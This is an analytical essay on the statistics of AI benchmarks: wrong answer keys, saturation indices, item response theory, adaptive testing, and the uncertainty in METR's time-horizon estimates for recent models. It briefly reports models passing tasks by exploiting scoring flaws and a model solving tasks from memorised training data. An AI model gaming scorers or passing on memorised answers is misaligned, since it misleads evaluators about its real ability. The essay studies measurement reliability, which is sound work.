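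Calibration methods tend to discard data from both ends of the scale. Li and colleagues removed items that more than 95% of models answered correctly, along with the weakest models, whose near-zero scores made the estimates unstable. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no calibration model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the estimates don't distinguish a slightly harder problem from an impossible one. These are the items needed to evaluate a stronger model.

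### Wrong answers and false ceilings

A model that scores near the top of a test makes so few mistakes that errors in the test itself start to matter. If a model's ability is four units above the difficulty of all 100 items, it gets about two of them wrong. If the answer key is wrong on two other items, about half of the model's apparent failures are errors in the test.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, was a standard benchmark for several years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 later reached 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so according to Lee a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. From 2024 on, leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, so close together that the differences could be noise.

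Wrong answer keys can create a ceiling below 100%, which can mislead people more than a perfect score because it looks like an ordinary measurement. Suppose that 7 of the 100 items have wrong keys and an extremely able model gets the other 93 right. An analyst who trusts the keys will estimate its ability as ln(93/7), or about 2.6 units above the items' difficulty, with a standard error of 0.4. A much stronger model would also score 93% and get the same estimate. This is model-form error again, because the analyst's curve rises to 100% while the true curve levels off at 93%.

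False ceilings matter most to people who need high reliability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. That probability is usually 50%, but for some jobs the 99% horizon would be more relevant. METR says measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. The share of broken or mislabelled tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If faulty tasks cap every model's success rate at 98%, the fitted rate doesn't reach 99% at any task length, so every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

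Statisticians can build a ceiling into the curve. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add a lower limit c for lucky guesses and an upper limit d, the chance that even an arbitrarily strong model matches the official answer:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Researchers collected the answers of 114 models to about 19,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they fitted one curve in which stronger models match the answer key more often and another in which stronger models match it less often. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys.

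However, GPT-5.4 made that judgment by combining the opinions of several strong models, so it would have counted a mistake they all shared as an error in the answer key. Land and Bikel also note that a low ceiling can mean that an item is too hard for the best models tested. Someone therefore still has to determine the right answers to the hardest items.

### What audits of answer keys found

Several groups have rechecked benchmark questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) rechecked samples from 15 older benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions, on which a perfect model could score 100%. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, checked chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all of HLE. OpenAI's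 *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* cover two benchmarks in which models fix bugs or add features in real software.

| Benchmark | Auditor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 older benchmarks | Vendrow and colleagues | 3,662 questions | 662 (18%) too flawed to keep |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | Text-only questions | 29% (± 3.7 points) conflict with published research |
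| HLE, all subjects | Zhai and colleagues | 2,500 questions | 668 sound as released, 1,143 repaired, 689 uncertain |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them | 59.4% flawed |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 731 tasks | 27.4% broken according to AI-assisted review, 34.1% according to engineers |

The rates vary a lot. Vendrow and colleagues removed no questions from two logic tests, but 352 of 600 from a test about photographs. They only inspected questions that at least one of several models got wrong, so their counts are minimums. For most of the benchmarks, bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The other failures were genuine. For example, most of the models they tried, which were current in January 2025, did not work out that when someone stirs coffee with a pen, it is the coffee that gets full of ink.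 Developers had attributed errors on the last few per cent of questions to noise and moved on to harder tests.

The estimated error rate also depends on the auditor's standard of proof. After FutureHouse published its figure, HLE's developers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disputed about 18% of them, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on Zhai and colleagues' corrected version than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong.

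FutureHouse blamed the way the developers had selected questions. Writers had to show that current models failed on them, and reviewers did not have to check the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes. Models usually fail questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers are marked wrong. If, for example, writers submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and models solve 90% of the rest, the filter keeps 97 sound questions and all 30 bad ones, raising the error rate from 3% to 24%.

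Faults in a test can also push scores up. On SWE-bench Verified, the faulty 59.4% of 138 tasks comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that wrote correct code but could not guess the tests' unstated requirements would therefore stop near 84%, and the best score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. But a model that has seen the answers in training can score higher than that limit. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned it in its written reasoning, from memory of the software's later versions.

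OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, which is possible partly because some of the tests accept incomplete work. OpenAI has withdrawn the recommendation.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are bunched together at a lower level, it calls the benchmark stagnated instead, because a new kind of model might still score clearly higher than the rest.

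To measure this they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The study's saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and scores of 95% and 93%. The study treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, here 100, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The standard error is then 3.4 points. Dividing the 2-point gap by this gives an R of 0.6 and an index of 0.70, which is just enough for the "high" category.

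By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. That number depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions instead of the full count. With all 10,000 questions counted, the standard error in the example would be a third of a point and the index practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, their ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated even if every model does badly on it.

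Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age remained one of the two strongest predictors in a regression that included the other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, though this is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

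Neither keeping the questions secret nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a detectable difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

For a safety decision, the relevant measure is the test's standard error at the ability of the model in question, rather than this kind of saturation. If five models all score 60%, the test cannot rank them but can still measure their ability fairly precisely.

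### What the remedies change

Adding more items of the same kind doesn't change what the test measures, but measuring a model four units above the items' difficulty takes 14 times as many items as measuring one at that difficulty with the same precision. The extra items help only if the error rate in the answer keys also falls.

When a test becomes too easy, most developers write harder items. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* because models had scored above 90% on MMLU. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises launching a benchmark when leading models score between 0.1% and 10%. It also reports that Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, suggested writing questions so hard that models would still score zero after a threefold improvement.

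On a test of 100 equal items with discrimination a = 1, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 0.33 if the model succeeds 10% of the time and 3.2 if it succeeds 0.1% of the time. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, nobody can yet tell whether it works. HLE avoided this problem because the best model scored 13.4% at the benchmark's launch and 44.7% by April 2026. Harder items can also change what a benchmark measures. A model may fail an obscure question about insects for reasons that have little to do with its reasoning ability, so a new benchmark may measure a different skill as well as a higher level of the old one.

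Adaptive testing draws on a fixed bank of items but chooses which ones to give each model. The program starts with an estimate of the model's ability, picks an item that is informative at that level, updates the estimate after each answer and stops when the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of 5,600 questions, Li and colleagues needed an average of 41 questions to get within about 0.16 units of the ability estimate from the full set. Hofmann and colleagues used a similar method on models still in training. Over the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around the same level, while the adaptive estimate kept rising. Their method also nearly always avoided mislabelled questions, which tend to have low discrimination.

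No selection method can find information that the items do not contain. A model stronger than all the calibration models soon reaches the items that none of them solved, and the program cannot rank those items. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models, though few may be available. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that the precision of item difficulties depends mainly on the number of distinct models, which running one model repeatedly does not increase.

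To test how well calibration carries over to newer models, Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and used it on 322 later ones. The average error in the ability estimates was 30 to 50% higher than when they split the models at random. That is a fairly mild deterioration, but they measured error against the estimate from the full set of items, and any fault in the items would affect both estimates.

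Adaptive testing also scores models by their position on an estimated ability scale instead of the share of tasks they solve. Li and colleagues describe two models that both got 83.3% on WinoGrande, a commonsense test, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on the harder questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, warns that models are harder to compare when they take different questions, and that the chosen questions may no longer represent the whole benchmark. If a test is meant to cover every stage of a cyberattack, its designers would have to make sure that the program selecting the questions doesn't skip one.

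Testers can also get more information from each answer. In a multiple-choice test, Takayama and Shimizu use the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, which can keep rising after the model has started to choose that option every time. But some companies do not disclose these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability to use. The test also then measures the model's confidence in a particular answer under a particular prompt, rather than whether it can solve the problem.

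If every model solves every item, researchers can still compare how much effort each one needs. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) estimates ability from accuracy and the length of a model's written reasoning, and applies this method to competition mathematics. The method does not help when a test is so hard that a model solves nothing, and the experiments had to leave such models out.

Scoring cost or speed makes efficiency part of what a test measures. Efficiency matters for some risks, because an attacker can repeat a cheap attack more often. But developers can set a model to reason for more or less time, so the score partly reflects that setting. A model that solves a two-hour task in half the time may also still fail at every two-week task.

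## METR's time horizon near the end of its task range

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as an amount of expert working time, which, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. But METR needs long tasks to measure long horizons, and by early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks it had.

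### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first times people on each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and typically about four people attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

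METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes how it tests models. Staff connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjust this setup on a small separate set of tasks. They then run the model on every task in the main suite, usually six or eight times each, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those results.

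METR then fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the probability p that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. The fit has to find two numbers for each model. When t = h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

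t = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon, β is the slope, and 1/4 is the ratio of failures to successes at an 80% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, about a tenth as long, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6.

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Some tasks closely resemble one another, so METR groups them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

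METR computes a confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. It refits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the procedure many times. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

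Repeated runs of the same task tend to give the same result, so they add less information than independent runs would. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs were unanimous, whereas a logistic fit with independent runs predicts about 60%. The number of different tasks therefore limits the precision of the horizon estimate much more than the number of runs does.

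### Where the tasks run out

In version 1.1 of the suite, dated January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that it added tasks because those behind the original calculation had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. The shortest task takes a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours.

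Within weeks Opus 4.6 had come close to the end of this range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR has more often had to guess how long those take humans.

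On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. In metrology, this limit would be called the upper end of a measuring interval. It has to lie well below the length of the longest task. According to the equation, a model with a 16-hour horizon and the same slope as Opus 4.6 would still succeed on 41% of 30-hour tasks. METR would therefore have hardly any evidence about where the model's success rate drops to 30% or 10%, and the shape of the lower part of the curve would come almost entirely from the equation.

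### Why easy tasks move the estimate

In March 2026 METR published a sensitivity analysis by Alexander Barry, who recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. In one check, he changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the model's results strictly better, but it lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours.

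In a likelihood fit, a few failures on easy tasks can outweigh a good deal of evidence from hard ones, because the penalty for a failure grows with the success rate that the curve predicted. The penalty is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted rate, so a failure adds 0.7 if the curve predicted 50% and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, perhaps because of a careless error or a fault in the task. A flatter curve that predicts 98% for the easy task instead of 99.9% reduces the penalty for that failure from 6.9 to 3.9. The flatter curve may fit the hard tasks less well, but this adds little to the penalty. If a model solves four of ten hard tasks and the curve predicts 50% for each, the total penalty is only 0.2 higher than if it had predicted 40%.

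Both curves still have to match the results in the middle of the range, where there are many tasks. A flatter curve is lower than a steep one on short tasks and higher on long ones, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. The table shows the success rates implied by the two pairs of horizons.

| Human time for the task | Curve fitted to actual results | Curve with every task under 15 minutes solved |
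|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The two curves cross at about five hours. If the suite had many tasks of 50 or 100 hours, their results would show whether 37% or 25% was closer, and failures on one-minute tasks would hardly matter. METR found that this change substantially lowered the horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon is nearest the end of the suite's task range.

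A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

### The choice of curve and of tasks

Barry also tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One gave every model the same slope, and another capped the success rate at 99.5% to allow for an occasional failure on a trivial task. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly, or smoothed the data without assuming an equation. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

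To compare the methods, he left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The common slope did best, though several other methods came close. This is a good test of how a curve behaves on tasks like those in the suite, but it can't show which curve is right at 60 hours, because no family contains a 60-hour task.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, and also tried a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but such curves can differ widely in their predictions for tasks much longer than the horizon. For a model with a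 12-hour horizon, the exponential curve predicts 18% success at 30 hours and 3% at 60 hours, while a logistic curve with the slope of Opus 4.6 predicts 37% and 28%.

The choice of tasks matters even more than the curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons move by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which are machine-learning optimisation problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of the five that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

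METR's explanation for the gap between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes is that a handful of tasks can have a large effect on one model's result. Contamination could also explain it but seems less likely. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones, and Opus 4.6 was also good at other optimisation tasks. If METR is right, 7 hours 11 minutes comes from a slightly different sample of tasks and is no more correct than 12 hours.

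### Noise in the human times

METR's curve treats the human time for each task as exact, although one engineer can easily take three times as long as another. Using tasks that several people had completed, Barry found that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. He also compared the times that METR's staff had estimated with later timings of people completing the same tasks, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

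Errors in task times don't cancel out at the end of the range, even though they go in both directions. Suppose 20 tasks all truly take eight hours. With errors of this size, a few will appear in the data as four-hour tasks and a few as 16-hour tasks. The tasks that look longest are therefore mostly ones whose recorded times are too long. When a model solves an apparent 16-hour task that really takes eight, its horizon rises more than it should.

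Barry estimated the size of this bias with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). He added extra random noise to the human times, refitted the curve and recorded how much the horizon rose. He repeated this with different amounts of noise, then extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no noise in the data. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

The second half of SIMEX extrapolates to less noise than the real data contain, and the result is uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes rose by 150%. He concluded that the true correction for the best models could be anything from no change to a 60% reduction. In a cruder check, he counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

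### An uncertainty budget for Opus 4.6

These results are enough for a rough uncertainty budget. A logarithmic scale is easiest to use because the errors multiply the horizon rather than add hours to it. On a natural-log scale, doubling the horizon adds 0.69 and halving it subtracts 0.69.

The bootstrap interval for the choice of tasks runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The natural logarithm of 66/5.3 is 2.52, and a 95% interval is about 3.92 standard uncertainties wide, so the standard uncertainty is 0.64. The other two components are ranges without a known distribution. If every value in a range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is the range's width divided by √12. A factor of 1.5 between curves is 0.41 wide on the log scale, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.12. A reduction of 0 to 60% for noise in the human times is 0.92 wide, which gives 0.26.

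| Source | Evidence | Correction | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours | none | 0.64 |
| Noise in human times | 36% reduction, with 0 to 60% possible | −0.45 | 0.26 |
| Choice of curve | Factor of 1.5 between methods | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| Combined | | −0.49 | 0.70 |

The first row is random error, which can't be corrected because another set of tasks could have moved the horizon either way. The noise in the human times pushes the horizons of the strongest models upwards on average, and that bias can be corrected. In the same way, a metrologist who knows that a thermometer reads two degrees too high subtracts two degrees and includes only the uncertainty of that correction in the budget. The correction for the curve is small because it overlaps with the correction for noise. After the noise adjustment, four of Barry's curves gave horizons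 between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, with a geometric mean of about 7 hours 20 minutes.

The corrected horizon is therefore 7.3 hours. The combined standard uncertainty of 0.70 gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 29 hours, a factor of about 3.9 in each direction. Leaving the estimate at 12 hours and treating the bias as random error would give a wider interval, 2.5 to 57 hours, with a centre that is still too high.

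More than 80% of the combined variance comes from the choice of tasks. Perfect human timings would reduce the factor of 3.9 only to 3.6, while four times as many independent task families would reduce it to about 2.3. The true upper limit is probably higher than 29 hours, because the bootstrap interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it, and a single standard uncertainty can't represent that asymmetry. The three sources of uncertainty also overlap a little, since each task drawn in the bootstrap includes any error in its human time.

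Some corrections may raise the horizon. METR averages only the successful human attempts. If three people finish a task in four hours and a fourth gives up after ten, the task counts as four hours long, although a typical professional would need longer. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If that holds for Opus 4.6, the corrected figure goes back up to between 9 and 11 hours, close to METR's original estimate. ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Adding the same uncertainty to the first row of the budget widens the interval by 8%, so it adds modestly to the random error in both calculations.

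### Human time as an uneven ruler

All these calculations assume that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the step from three minutes to 30 is as large as the step from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models.

They first gave each task its own difficulty, θ, which the fit estimates mainly from which models solved the task. They then let a flexible curve f describe how average difficulty depends on human time:

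θ = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The two effects allow a task to be harder or easier than others of the same length. METR's method in effect assumes that f is a straight line. In the new fit, f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is barely harder for a language model than a two-minute one. A model's horizon could therefore rise from three minutes to 30 with only a small gain in ability, while a rise from 30 minutes to 300 would require a much larger gain.

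Wedgwood's clay scale had the same kind of fault, but he had too few readings, only two, to detect the bend. Nguyen and Fithian had hundreds of tasks, so they could test their curve on task families they had left out. It predicted those results better than the straight line did on all 12 accuracy measures they used. Much of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide, so the flat stretch gives little reason to change the estimate for Opus 4.6.

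Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the straight line to hold for tasks longer than those in the suite. The function f might be flat again between two days and two weeks, perhaps because a model that can organise two days of work can usually keep going. A slightly better model would then appear to have a horizon several times as long. If f became steep instead, because longer projects need some skill that models lack, large improvements in a model would barely lengthen its horizon. The usual checks on a straight-line fit would not reveal either change.

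Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's chart with a plot that leaves out human time at the last step and shows only each model's estimated ability. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own horizons did. METR's straight line may therefore reflect general ability on the suite, with labels in minutes that are somewhat inaccurate in places.

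### The longer tasks of November 2026

As models neared the end of its task range, METR wrote longer tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results from the second version of the method, TH2, and a separate capability index, MCI, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2 has more open-ended tasks than the earlier suite, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer.

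The doubling time in the update is 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives four months for the original plot. Horizons grow tenfold in a year at the newer rate and eightfold at the older one. The 10% difference in doubling time is small enough that a change of tasks could explain it, so it is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

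Adding longer tasks would let METR interpolate over part of the range where it now extrapolates, much as the metal–carbon fixed points did for temperature. The benefit depends on how accurately METR knows the length of those tasks. Paying several engineers to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, but an estimated length is less precise than an average of several measured times. In Barry's analysis, the standard uncertainty of a single estimated time was 1.05 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.78/√4, or 0.39, for the average of four timed attempts. It would therefore take about seven estimated tasks to fix a point on the scale as precisely as one task that four people had completed.

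The figure of 1.05 also comes from tasks that people had both estimated and finished, which are at the shorter end of the scale. Nobody has shown that experts are equally good at estimating a month of work. People might underestimate long projects in general, in which case the estimates for long tasks would all be too low, and adding more such tasks would not help. METR could check this by having people complete even a few of the longest tasks and comparing their times with the estimates.

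According to Newsroom America, time horizons continued to grow exponentially in some areas, but models were weaker on open-ended tasks that called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful. One likely cause is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which works well in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to questions such as which line of research to pursue. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results.

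If models improve at different rates on the two kinds of task, it is unclear what a single horizon measures. METR had already warned that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A suite with more judgement tasks could give a shorter horizon for the same model, and a change in the mix of tasks between versions could look like a change in the speed of progress.

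### The trend and the level

Some people read the level off the chart, for instance that Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks half the time, and others read off the trend, which is the number of months horizons take to double. The trend is much less sensitive to mistakes in the human times. Suppose METR's contractors are slow, so that every task time is too long by a factor of k. The logistic curve depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the task time, so every horizon is also too long by a factor of k. Dividing a later horizon by an earlier one cancels k, so the doubling time stays the same.

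The contractors METR hired could all have been faster or slower than typical professionals. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a shared error as large as the usual difference in speed between two engineers would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An error in human completion times that grows with task length distorts the measured doubling time of the horizon. METR may have given its harder tasks to its better engineers, and ErnestScribbler could not test this without further data from METR. If the engineers were typical on eight-minute tasks but twice as fast as typical professionals on eight-hour ones, with a gradual change in between, METR would record a 60-fold rise in horizon (5.9 doublings) between those lengths. Using typical professionals' times would give a 120-fold rise (6.9 doublings),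 so a measured doubling time of 4 months would correspond to a true one of 3.4 months.

METR's case for the trend rests on more than the human times. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The 80% horizons follow a very similar trend to the 50% ones. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differed. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticize how METR converts time into difficulty, do not challenge the exponential growth. This is good evidence about the years when models were well inside the suite's range, but weaker evidence about the most recent points, which matter most in judging whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down.

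The level of the time horizon has weaker support, and METR qualifies it in several ways. A two-hour task in the suite is one that a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's job.

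*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's time horizon with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam produced these estimates by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units rather than using METR's own measurements, so they include whatever error the conversion adds beyond the range of METR's tasks.

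Still, a factor of 33 is too large to be ordinary measurement error. Its natural logarithm is 3.5, five times the combined standard uncertainty in the budget for Opus 4.6. Either the conversion is badly wrong at the top of the scale, or work inside a company is a different quantity from success on METR's tasks. Both explanations are plausible, and the second is consistent with METR's warnings.

How much this matters depends on whether the gap is stable. If real work lags behind the suite by a constant factor of 33, models will reach any given level in real work about five doublings, or a year and a half, later than the chart suggests. An error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the date by only four or five months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.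 If that continues, the trend on METR's tasks will not hold for real work. However, four months is a short period, in which horizons would have doubled only about once at METR's rate.

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that no existing measure of AI ability is an interval scale, where each unit is the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, he says, nobody can establish that AI is improving exponentially or that progress has stalled. The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes is a clear example, since a tenfold rise in horizon there reflects much less improvement than a tenfold rise elsewhere.

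Lewis's objection does not affect the narrower claim. Human working time does have equal units, and it is a factual question whether models have gone from solving half of the four-hour tasks in a particular suite to solving half of the eight-hour ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* recommends reading horizons this way, as summaries that depend on the tasks and the people timed. But a developer's safety threshold of, say, a 40-hour horizon makes sense only if 40 hours on the suite corresponds to some known ability to do harm or to speed up research, and a stable doubling time does not establish that correspondence.

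## Linking harder tests to older ones on a common scale

Scores on an old test can't be compared directly with scores on the harder test that replaces it. A model that gets 50% on the new test may be far better than one that got 90% on the old one. Linking puts both sets of scores on one scale, which requires the tests to have something in common.

Two tests can be placed on a common scale if they share items. If a test for ten-year-olds and a test for eleven-year-olds include the same 15 questions, the groups' results on those questions show how far apart the groups are, and the difficulty of all the other questions can be worked out from that. The tests can also share test-takers. If the same people take both, any consistent difference in their results comes from the tests. Some designs do both. Schools rely mostly on shared items, because children get tired and learn things between sittings.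 AI researchers mostly use shared test-takers, because a language model can start each question afresh.

### A link made by three models

Suppose three models take an old test and a new one. Within each test, all items are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1. A model that answers a fraction p of the items correctly then has an ability ln(p/(1 − p)) units above the items' difficulty.

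| Model | Old test | Units above old items | New test | Units above new items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 1.0 | 14% | −1.8 | 2.8 |
| B | 88% | 2.0 | 23% | −1.2 | 3.2 |
| C | 95% | 2.9 | 48% | −0.1 | 3.0 |

The differences average 3.0, so the new items are about 3.0 units harder. A stronger model that scores 88% on the new test is 2.0 units above the new items and therefore 5.0 units above the old ones. It would have scored 99.3% on the old test, hardly more than a model one unit weaker.

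The three differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, so their average has a standard error of 0.2/√3, or 0.12. If a third and a fourth test are each linked to the previous one equally well, expressing a result from the fourth test on the first test's scale means adding three shifts. If their errors are independent, the combined standard error is √3 × 0.12, or 0.2. If the errors all go in the same direction, they add up to 0.35. That could happen if developers always trained their models hardest for the newest benchmark, which would make each new test look easier than it is.

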